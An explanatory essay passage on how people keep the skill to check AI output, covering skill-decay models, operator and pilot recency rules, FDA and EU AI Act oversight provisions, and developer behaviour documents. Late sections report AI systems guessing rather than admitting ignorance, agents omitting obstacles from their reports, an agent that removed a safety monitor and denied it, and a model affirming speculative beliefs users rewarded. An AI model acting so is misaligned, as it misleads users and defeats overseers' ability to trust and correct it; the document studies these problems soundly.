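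A faded skill matters less if the result is easy to check without it. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer without redoing the work, from unbounded ones, which need almost as much skill as the work itself. For example, an AI might report that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Finding those two numbers by hand takes some effort, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them.

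Now suppose a fish farmer asks an AI how many fish a pond will contain in five years. There are 100 fish now, and the number has been doubling every year. The AI calculates 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200. The farmer can check the multiplication, but it doesn't show whether doubling is the right assumption. If the pond has food for only 1,000 fish, growth will slow as it fills up. A standard model of such growth gives, after *t* years,

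1,000 / (1 + 9 × 2⁻ᵗ)

This comes to 182 fish after one year, close to the 200 that doubling predicts, but only 780 after five. Counting the fish after one year would hardly reveal the mistake. Someone has to know enough about fish and ponds to question the assumption, and that person could probably have made the forecast without help.

A quick test is enough when passing it settles what the user wants to know, but many tests settle only part of it. Checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 rules out 1.4, but 0.3 would pass and could still be wrong. In colonoscopy, a doctor can catch a false alarm by quickly examining the spot that the AI has marked. Missed adenomas are more dangerous, and to find one the doctor has to search the rest of the bowel, which amounts to doing the whole examination.

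Osano probably overstates how much skill the harder checks need. People can often follow a foreign language that they speak badly, and an editor can spot a weak plot without being able to write a novel. Osano accepts that students may be able to learn to judge proofs without writing them unaided. But they still have to learn somehow, and Osano cites research in which undergraduates were often poor at deciding whether a proof was valid and relied on its format and symbols. People usually gain the knowledge they need for checking by doing the work, though there may be other ways. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they did well on the quiz.

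### Skills that people can reasonably give up

Nobody can keep every skill, and some losses are worth accepting. Most people no longer do long division by hand and can use the time for something more useful. Gan and Gan point out that an organization may let a checking skill shrink without being complacent, because the skill takes time to maintain and adds less as the automated checker improves.

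In colonoscopy, AI could benefit patients overall even if doctors who rely on it lose some skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that AI raises the rate by 8.1 points when it is on, and that relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, both compared with the rate before AI. The average detection rate is then higher than before AI if AI is on in more than 6 / (8.1 + 6), or about 43 percent, of examinations.

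The benefit may be smaller. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in those trials were already doing worse without AI because they were used to having it. If that accounted for 6 of the 8.1 points, the true gain would be 2.1 points, and AI would have to be on in at least 74 percent of examinations for the gain to offset the loss. A hospital where the system rarely fails could still accept that, but its doctors would also need enough skill to notice what the AI misses.

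Arithmetic by hand is the usual example of a skill that people gave up safely. Teachers feared that calculators would stop students from understanding arithmetic. According to Osano, this did not happen because students learned what the operations meant before using calculators for them, and because a calculator could not do the rest of the work, such as deciding what to calculate. AI can attempt that work too, so the tool's limits no longer force students to learn it. Osano adds that AI, unlike a calculator, can be wrong in ways that a beginner cannot detect. Its errors have become rarer, but that doesn't help a beginner recognize the ones that remain.

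Whether people learn a skill before they delegate it may matter more than whether they delegate it at all. An adult who understands division but no longer does it by hand can still see that 4,000 divided by 8 is not 50, because 8 times 50 is only 400. A child who has only ever divided with a calculator may not know that this check exists.

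## How much checking skill to keep, and how

An organization that lets some of its checking skill lapse still has to decide how much to keep for when its software fails. In September 2026, Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, published a mathematical model of this decision. The model represents skill as a number, so an organization can compare what its staff can do unaided with what it would need them to do.

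### Putting a number on skill

Suppose a hospital pharmacist and a software program both check prescriptions for dosing errors. Wrong prescriptions usually look more suspicious than correct ones. A pharmacist who starts querying anything slightly odd will catch more errors but also query more correct prescriptions. The detection rate rises without any gain in skill, so a measure of skill must also account for the false-alarm rate.

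The sensitivity index, written *d*′ and pronounced "d prime", does this. Imagine plotting how suspicious each prescription looks to the pharmacist, with one curve for the right prescriptions and another for the wrong ones. The model assumes that both are bell curves of the same width. The index is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. If *d*′ is 0, the curves coincide and the pharmacist is guessing. The formula is

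*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* gives the point on a bell curve below which a given percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the peak. Half of the curve lies below the peak, so *z*(50%) = 0. Likewise, *z*(90%) = 1.282 and *z*(5%) = −1.645. To catch 90 percent of errors while querying 5 percent of correct prescriptions, the pharmacist needs a *d*′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.926.

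The square of *d*′ is useful because it adds across independent sources of evidence. If the pharmacist could average two equally good and independent impressions of each prescription, the random variation would shrink by a factor of √2. The curves would then be √2 times as far apart relative to their width, so *d*′² would double. Someone who makes the best use of two independent sources with *d*′ values of 3 and 4 has a combined *d*′ of √(9 + 16), or 5.

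Gan and Gan divide the total *d*′² into what people could manage without training in the task, what their skill adds, and what the automated checker adds. In their example, the first part is 0.25, so people with neither training nor the checker would catch only about 13 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

By these figures, the pharmacy's staff need a *d*′² of 2.926², or 8.56, to catch 90 percent of errors without the software, so their skill must supply 8.56 − 0.25 = 8.31. If they now catch half of the errors unaided, their *d*′ is 1.645 and their skill is 1.645² − 0.25 = 2.46, so they would need about 3.4 times as much. But if the software adds 6.25, the total at their current skill rises to 8.96 and the detection rate to 91.1 percent. A manager who looked only at results with the software running would think the pharmacy had met its target.

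### Why a better checker leaves less skill

Skill prevents fewer errors when the software already catches most of them. By the same formula, if the staff with a skill of 2.46 gain one more unit, they catch about 11 more errors in every 100 without software. They catch about 7 more with the weakest of the three checkers that Gan and Gan consider, 2 more with the middle one, and only 0.1 more with the best.

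Practice and training cost money, so an organization has reason to pay for them only as long as the added skill costs less than the errors it would prevent. When the software improves, it makes fewer errors, so the organization keeps less skill. If the software then fails, the staff catch fewer errors than they would have if the software had always been worse.

Gan and Gan simulated organizations that minimize the combined cost of errors, practice and training. Each organization loses 15 percent of its skill per period unless practice or training replaces it, and its checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

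| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection rate while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures are calculated from inputs that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and different costs or rates of skill loss would give different results. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because they prove that the direction follows from their assumptions.

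Over a long simulated history, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. The organization with the best checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors and the other misses 23.0 percent.

An organization that bears only part of the harm from its mistakes has less reason to keep its checking skill. With the middle checker, an organization that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, that organization catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

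### Where the result fails

The argument depends on people and software being able to substitute for each other. But some tools make expertise more valuable, such as a scanner whose images only a specialist can interpret. Gan and Gan suggest testing for this by measuring whether the software adds more to *d*′² for skilled people than for others. If it does, better software may give the organization a reason to keep more skill.

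Their mathematics also allows exceptions. When the limit on false alarms is very strict, a better checker can make skill more useful. Someone who may query only 1 percent of correct prescriptions has to be very suspicious before querying anything. At first, extra evidence of any kind brings few errors up to that threshold, but each further addition brings up more. At a 1 percent limit, a better checker makes skill more useful only where the detection rate is between about 4 and 28 percent. This cannot happen if the limit is above about 2.3 percent, or if untrained people using the checker would already catch at least half of the errors.

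The result also doesn't hold if people add nothing while the checker works. Their skill then matters only when the checker fails, so improving how well it performs when it works doesn't change the skill's value. If training can easily replace lost practice, or if the skill hardly fades, a better checker may only slightly reduce what people can do alone.

Two further assumptions often fail in practice. You can add the squares only if the sources are independent. A pharmacist and a program that both use the same faulty dosing table will miss the same errors. The model also covers only failures that somebody has noticed. It would not have helped the officers of the Royal Majesty, who did not know that their GPS had lost its signal.

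### Setting a minimum

A policy that minimizes average loss gives little weight to rare failures, so a hospital might reasonably want its pharmacists to catch at least half of all dosing errors on any day, including days when the software fails.

In the simulation, such a minimum adds nothing to the total cost with the weakest and middle checkers, because those organizations already meet it. With the best checker, it raises the total cost by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units. An organization could therefore buy the best checker, pay to keep the skill, and still have a much lower total cost than with the middle checker, which is 1.203. With a minimum, the organization also doesn't need to estimate how often failures will happen, which is hard to do from a short history.

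A minimum also helps when errors cluster in time. For example, a software update might disable the checker and introduce mistakes on the same day. Gan and Gan also consider an attacker who waits for the checker to fail. Even with the best checker, staff then miss 78.5 percent of errors, compared with a long-run average of 8.8 percent. A minimum limits this damage if the attacker makes the kind of error the staff have trained to find. It protects less against other kinds of error, or against more attempts than the staff have time to inspect.

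### Why retraining comes too late

Retraining staff after the software fails works only if they can cope until the training takes effect. Suppose the pharmacy needs a skill level of 1, a number Gan and Gan chose for easy arithmetic. It loses 10 percent of its skill each month, and training that starts when the software fails takes effect four months later.

| Skill at the start | At the failure | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
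|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1 |

A pharmacy that starts with exactly what it needs falls short within a month. To have 1 left after three months of losses, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372. In general, if a share *q* of the skill survives each period and new training first counts after *L* periods,

starting skill = skill needed / *q*^(*L* − 1)

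At the same rate of loss, an eight-month delay would raise the starting requirement to about 2.09. The requirement falls if newly trained staff are already due to arrive, if the software comes back sooner, or if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice.

Long failures make it more tempting to delay preparing, and also more dangerous. Gan and Gan compare two checkers that are both down 20 percent of the time, one in scattered periods and the other in long spells. Compared with the scattered case, long spells make the first unit of skill worth about 78 percent more once the checker has failed, but about 20 percent less while it is working, which is when the organization would have to prepare.

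### Rules on recent practice

Two American industries require people to keep in practice. One is nuclear power, where a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. That is 56 to 60 hours, or roughly a ninth of a full-time job. The eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* defines an active operator as someone who holds a position on the shift that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties, so just sitting in the control room is not enough.

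Gan and Gan report that operators who work fewer shifts than required must complete 40 hours of supervised shift duties before they return. All licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary. These exercises matter because an operator can work every required shift without seeing anything go wrong.

The cost of all this is hard to find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the paperwork for its operator-licence rules takes 94 respondents a total of 171,299 hours a year, or about 1,800 hours each, which is close to one full-time job. That figure covers reporting and record-keeping for licensing as a whole, but not the training itself. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The summary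 of the proposal does not mention the minimum number of shifts.

eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. Pilots who don't meet this requirement must make three more, supervised by a check pilot, who can require extra manoeuvres before certifying them. One of these takeoffs must include a simulated engine failure, and one of the landings must use radio guidance in the lowest visibility the airline is approved for.

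Pilots can do all of this in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, and many domestic pilots also made them during the pandemic. The rule keeps pilots familiar with takeoff and landing, but it doesn't require them to fly by hand in between, so a pilot could satisfy it with very little practice at locating the aircraft without the computer.

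In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations. It had seen handling errors increase and noted that constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. Three years later, the summary of a DOT Office of Inspector General audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, gave the FAA's estimate that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time. But the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more than before, according to AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills*. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, PBS reported.

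The audit is now ten years old, but other organizations could easily repeat the mistake. A company that encourages staff to do some work without AI won't know whether they do unless it keeps records, and even good records would show only how much people practise. Gan and Gan would set the minimum according to how many errors people have to catch, which requires testing them.

### Planted errors

Natural errors are often too rare to test how well someone catches them. If 1 prescription in 500 is wrong, a pharmacist would have to review 50,000 to encounter 100 errors. Testers can instead plant errors in cases they have already verified. Programmers have done something similar since the 1970s, inserting faults into software to see whether their tests find them.

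The cases should be new to the staff and include some correct ones, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Testing the same people with and without the software shows how much it adds to their *d*′², and scoring the software alone on the same cases shows how much it could add. If people gain less than that, they may be relying on the same evidence as the software or not fully using its advice, although a pass-or-fail warning also loses some information. Repeating the software-only test on current cases can reveal a drop in accuracy before anyone notices a failure.

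Small tests measure checking skill imprecisely. Suppose staff who catch half of the errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate review 100 prescriptions with errors and 100 without. Gan and Gan calculate that the estimate of *d*′ would have a standard error of about 0.25. The usual margin of error would therefore cover detection rates from about 31 to 69 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Much of this uncertainty comes from having only about five false alarms. With 400 correct prescriptions instead of 100, the standard error would fall to 0.16.

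Even the smaller test could show that a skill of 2.46 is well short of 8.31, but it could not detect the 15 percent loss of skill that the simulated organization suffers in one period without practice. To detect a loss that small, the pharmacy would need more cases, longer gaps between tests, or combined results from many people. Each extra case takes staff time, and someone has to establish the right answer beforehand.

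Whether to announce the test depends on what the pharmacy wants to learn. Pharmacists who know they are taking a test will probably pay more attention than usual, so the result shows what they can do. Errors planted without warning in an ordinary shift show whether they use that ability, but a planted error that everyone misses could reach a patient unless somebody is ready to remove it.

Staff can also learn to spot the kinds of error that are planted without getting better at finding others. A pharmacist who catches most planted decimal-point errors may still miss a dangerous combination of two correctly dosed medicines.

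### Simulators and scheduled work without AI

Simulators let people practise handling rare problems without putting anyone at risk. The best evidence that Gan and Gan cite is a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which combined earlier studies of medical training. It found that simulation with deliberate practice (repeated work on particular weaknesses, with feedback) outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills.

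This supports using simulators to teach a defined procedure. It is weaker evidence that they can preserve the judgment people gain from years of varied cases, because a simulator contains only the problems its designers thought to include. Reactor operators can practise their own plant's procedures on a replica of its control room. For many office jobs, old cases with known outcomes could serve as a cheaper simulator. An insurer could have its staff decide last year's claims again from the original files, provided they don't remember the answers.

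Regularly working without AI lets people practice on real cases, but it is slower. Suppose an insurer's staff take 5 minutes to review a claim with AI and 10 without it. Reviewing one claim in ten without AI raises the average to 5.5 minutes, or 10 percent more staff time. Those claims would also lose the AI's check for errors. The insurer could avoid that by running the AI after the person has decided, which would also give the person feedback on anything they missed.

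It is hard to say how much unaided work is enough, because the studies of pilots and colonoscopy doctors did not randomly assign people different amounts of it. Gan and Gan propose an experiment that would provide better evidence. An employer would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, regularly test everyone without it, and randomly choose some teams for extra training. The results would show whether the tool reduces unaided performance and whether training can prevent the loss. They expect a decline only where the tool removes more practice than training restores.

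In their simulation, an organization that needs less skill gives up routine practice before it gives up all training. This is because they assume that the first few hours of training maintain skill more cheaply than practice on real work, and that further training gets steadily more expensive. An organization that finds good training hard to design might do better to keep the practice.

### Accepting more false alarms or pausing work

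People can catch more errors without becoming more skilled if they are willing to query more correct cases. The table gives the skill needed to meet three targets without the software.

| Share of errors to catch | Skill needed at a 5% false-alarm rate | Skill needed at a 20% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

Suppose the software fails and the pharmacy has 1,000 prescriptions to review, 20 of them wrong. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, staff with a skill of 2.46 catch 10 errors and query 49 correct prescriptions. At a 20 percent rate, they catch about 16 errors but query 196 correct prescriptions. If each query takes five minutes, catching the six extra errors takes about 12 more hours. That may be well worth it for dangerous medicines, but hardly for vitamin tablets. Someone also has to answer the extra queries, and a doctor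 who gets four times as many calls may start approving prescriptions without looking at them.

The pharmacy could also delay prescriptions until the software returns. Gan and Gan point out that an organization that can safely delay its decisions may need little or no skill in reserve. A software company can often postpone an update for a week, but a hospital patient cannot wait that long for an antibiotic. The pharmacy could delay routine prescriptions and assign its most skilled pharmacists to the urgent ones, so it could keep a smaller group of people in practice.

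A hospital could also use a second automated checker or arrange to borrow pharmacists from a nearby hospital. Either can replace some of the staff's own skill if it is available before the next important decision. A second checker is of little use if it runs on the network that has just failed, and the nearby hospital may have no one to spare if it uses the same software.

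## What laws and AI developers require

A hospital can maintain its pharmacists' skills and still buy software that gives them no information they can check. Some laws now push suppliers to provide such information, or require organizations to appoint someone who can overrule the software. AI developers also publish documents about how their models should treat the people who rely on them.

### Clinical software that doctors can check

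The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, and the makers may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

Congress has in effect let clinicians check the software instead of a regulator, provided it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work from medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions, so software that advises patients does not qualify. Finally, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

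For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends giving the clinician four kinds of information. The examples in the table are for an imaginary program that suggests treatments for kidney failure.

| What the clinician should see | Example | What it helps the clinician judge |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, intended user and intended patients | For adults with kidney failure | Whether the program suits this patient |
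| The data it needs and how to obtain them | Diagnosis, age and a recent potassium test | Whether the record contains the right data |
| How the developer built and tested it | The guidelines it follows, and study results by age group | How reliable it usually is |
| The patient's relevant details, including anything missing or unexpected | No potassium result on file | Whether the recommendation fits this patient |

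FDA wants all this in plain language, with the most useful details first, so that clinicians aren't overloaded. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the requirement for independent review, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's general risk of heart trouble from a few routine facts. If the same program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or a stroke is also a device.

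FDA's reasoning is based partly on automation bias, which it expects to get worse when people have to act quickly. It also considers how much of the decision the software automates. But people can be short of time without an emergency. A doctor with 40 routine results to sign before lunch may barely look at any of them. FDA's examples of exempt software assume that the clinician will have "sufficient time and training".

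The January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version. According to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, which makes little practical difference, and still did not define "time critical". One reference to urgency remained under the third criterion, perhaps by mistake, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. FDA issued a corrected version of the guidance on January 29.

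The treatment of single recommendations changed more. In 2022, FDA expected exempt software to offer options and treated a specific recommendation as a sign that the software was a device. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This spares doctors lists padded with bad options, but it also leaves them with nothing to compare the recommendation with, so they depend more on being able to see its basis.

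### Whether a description lets anyone check one patient

A description of an algorithm is mostly evidence about patients in general. If a program recommended the right treatment for 90 of 100 patients in a trial, the doctor knows the odds but not whether the recommendation is right for the current patient. Results for separate groups are more useful. If the program was right for 95 percent of patients under 65 and 70 percent of those over 80, the doctor has a good reason to look harder at the recommendation for an 82-year-old, but still needs information to check it against.

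Two of FDA's examples fail for this reason. One program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases and reports summary results, but does not adequately disclose which facts the program takes from the patient's record or which ones influenced the recommendation. The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It shows which patient data it used, but doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient. FDA classifies both as devices, although neither supports an urgent decision.

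One exempt program described in the guidance shows how a patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline, so a doctor can check the match. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug only when potassium is below 5.0, and the program displays "potassium 4.1, March 3". A doctor who has this morning's result of 5.6 can see that the recommendation is out of date without knowing how the program works.

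The check is much harder when a model combines hundreds of facts and no guideline connects them to the recommendation. A list of the most influential facts doesn't let the doctor redo the calculation. The doctor can use the patient's chart to make a separate decision and then compare the two, but that takes as long as working without the program.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article about AI and misdiagnosis, argues that language models fail the test of independent review. Clinicians cannot usefully inspect the calculations behind a model's answers, and the model's account of its own reasoning is also generated output. The model may also invent citations or cite real sources that do not support its claims.

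This objection is strong if the "basis" for a model's advice means the model's explanation, but weaker if it means the evidence for the recommendation. A doctor who reads the right paragraph of a guideline can check a dose however the model arrived at it, just as a proof checker can test a proof without knowing how an AI found it. This requires that the citations lead to that paragraph and that the doctor open them. The exemption depends on what the software enables a clinician to do, but FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test it with users, and the four criteria set no minimum detection rate.

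### Human overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of it.

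Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations must also monitor the systems and keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months.

These articles are clearest about authority and give much less detail about evidence and time. Suppose a recruiter oversees software that ranks 500 job applicants and shows the best 20. The recruiter can reject any of the 20 but cannot find a good applicant among the other 480 without seeing their applications. Reading all 500 for two minutes each would take about 17 hours. A regulator might decide that "support" includes access to the rejected applications and time to sample them, but the articles do not state this explicitly.

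Article 26 also does not define competence. American reactor operators have to work a minimum number of shifts and take an operating test every year, but Article 26 requires no test or minimum amount of recent practice. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection on its own, since overseers who know about it can still miss errors when busy. An organization could probably meet much of Article 26 with a training certificate and an override button, without ever learning how many errors its overseers catch.

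The strictest provision covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Even this may not provide independent evidence, because two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph can easily make the same mistake. Evidence from another source, such as a train ticket, might show that the person was in another city.

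The six-month minimum for logs is also short. Under Robodebt, the government pursued people over benefits paid years earlier. Someone facing a similar claim where the AI Act applies might find that the organization had lawfully deleted its logs, unless another law required it to keep them.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law took effect on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the rules for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers both articles, which are in the part of the Act that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies as postponed. For AI in some products that already have safety rules, such as toys, the date is August 2, 2028.

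### Anthropic's standard for trust

Most everyday chatbot use falls outside both laws. When someone asks about a lease or a rash, the model's behavior may be the only protection, and that depends largely on its developer. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training.

A passage on "epistemic autonomy", people's ability to think and form beliefs for themselves, warns that AI can damage human thinking by manipulating people and encouraging complacency and dependence. The passage tells Claude to take it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out.

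Askell and Carlsmith think it is healthy to rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, even for information that one cannot easily verify, as long as the source is reliable and trust in it is "suitably sensitive to this reliability". They want Claude to help create conditions in which people's trust in AI meets this standard.

The second condition, that trust be sensitive to reliability, is easy to overlook. Suppose two people ask the same accurate chatbot about their medicines. One has never checked an answer, but started using the chatbot after a pharmacists' group tested it and would stop if the group withdrew its approval. The other uses it because they like its friendly manner. Both get correct answers today, but if an update makes the chatbot worse, only the first is likely to find out.

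Much of the evidence suggests that people's trust often responds to things other than accuracy, such as a chatbot's warm style or the mere presence of citations. A developer who took the standard seriously would want to know whether these features raise trust more when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

The standard is also hard for outsiders to apply. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and they concede that this sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". If Claude had to name a source for every statement about a drug dose, anyone could count the violations, but it's much harder to count the times Claude failed to encourage healthy trust. Askell and Carlsmith prefer judgement because such a rule would work badly in some conversations, but this makes it harder for users to hold the company accountable. They also acknowledge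 that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

A model can warn people about answers it is unsure of, but not about mistakes it doesn't recognize. People can adjust their trust in response to those mistakes only if somebody finds them using evidence from outside the model.

### OpenAI's defaults on human agency

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the document around five values, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is honesty about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

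The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, compared OpenAI's revised Model Spec with the August version. The revision adds a default for requests that conflict with a user's stated goal of building a skill. The model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between having it do the work and doing the work together, without turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

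Other additions concern memory. The model should distinguish what a user said in earlier conversations from what it inferred, and it should not make unsupported claims about what it has stored or deleted. A user cannot easily check such claims from inside a conversation.

The new version of the Model Spec also limits how far a model may go in protecting people from themselves. OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding what somebody "really" wants, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sums this up as warning people and then letting them go ahead.

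His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The default on skills illustrates the problem. If someone has said they want to learn statistics and then asks for a finished analysis, offering a choice is plainly sensible. But an accountant who has AI draft every tax return may lose the knowledge needed to check the returns without ever having said they wanted to keep it. The default, as described, would not apply to them, and raising the subject with every return would be the kind of lecture that OpenAI wants to avoid.

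People may also choose badly when a model offers them the choice. In the school mathematics experiment, the tutor that avoided harming exam results was restricted to giving hints. Under OpenAI's default, those students could still have asked for the solutions. A school can impose a hints-only tutor, but OpenAI has good reasons not to impose one on adults working to a deadline.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Rules make a company's conduct easier to check, because a tester can write a request that should trigger a rule and see what the model does. However, OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rulebook, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

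### A reply that someone can check

Suppose a café owner uploads two years of electricity bills and asks an AI model why the cost has risen. The model could reply that it rose by 24 percent because of higher prices and the new freezer. It could also give the same answer in a form that is easier to check:

> Your electricity cost £4,800 in 2024 and about £5,940 in 2025, leaving out the standing charge. According to the January 2025 bill, the price went from 24p to 27p a unit, which accounts for £600 of the increase. The other £540 is from using about 2,000 more units. The extra use began in June. You mentioned buying a freezer that month, so I suspect the freezer, but the bills don't show what used the power. I couldn't open the August 2025 bill, so I estimated it from July and September. You could test this by putting a plug-in energy meter on the freezer for a day. If the freezer is the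 cause, the meter should show about 9 units. If it shows 2 or 3, something else is using most of the extra power.

The owner can confirm the new price by opening one bill, and can see that blaming the freezer is a guess based on timing. The owner also learns from the reply that one month is missing, which they could not have guessed from the total. The meter provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model. The prediction of 9 units a day comes from spreading 2,000 extra units over the 214 days from June to December, and stating it beforehand makes a different result harder to explain away.

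This reply takes longer to read, and someone who only wanted a rough idea might prefer the short version. A reply in this form could also include a false claim that the model had read a bill, and experiments on explanations and highlighted facts suggest that a reply can look well supported and still lead people to miss errors. But the owner can test each part of this reply with very little effort.

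### How models behave when they lack an answer

Tests from late 2026 show large differences in how often models admit they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) puts this rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives the rates for the other three models below.

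The last two columns show what these rates would mean for a user if every model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions.

| Model | Guessed when it lacked the right answer | Wrong answers per 100 questions (calculated) | Share of the answers given that are wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 7% |
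| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 3% |

The calculated columns do not rank the models, because the models differ in how much knowledge they hold and the firm ran them at different effort settings. Still, users have a reason to look elsewhere when a model declines to answer, whereas a confident guess looks just like knowledge. Developers can train a model to decline more often, but one that declines too readily will withhold correct answers.

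Models that carry out tasks can mislead people by leaving things out. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is like leaving August out of the electricity analysis without telling the owner. The work may look complete, so the user has no reason to search for the gap.

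Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the same model may be more or less candid depending on the product. Users can get some protection by asking which steps failed, although the answer also comes from the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A record of the agent's actions kept by separate software is better evidence than the agent's own account.

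In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used an AI classifier to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that they could distort someone's beliefs about reality, their values or their actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations, or roughly 1,150 in the sample, showed severe potential to distort beliefs. In a typical case, Claude emphatically confirmed a speculative theory that it should have questioned.

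These cases are rare, but they still affect many people when a system has millions of users. The researchers measured potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what a person went on to believe or do. The result most relevant to Anthropic's own standard is that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to others. If that pattern is general, approval is a poor sign of whether trust is warranted, and training models to win approval could make the problem worse.

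### Whether each person has to be able to check

These rules reflect an old dispute about whether people can reasonably believe what they cannot check. The philosopher John Locke thought that other people's opinions, even true ones, make us "not one jot the more knowing". If he was right, a person who accepts an AI's answer without examining the evidence gains very little.

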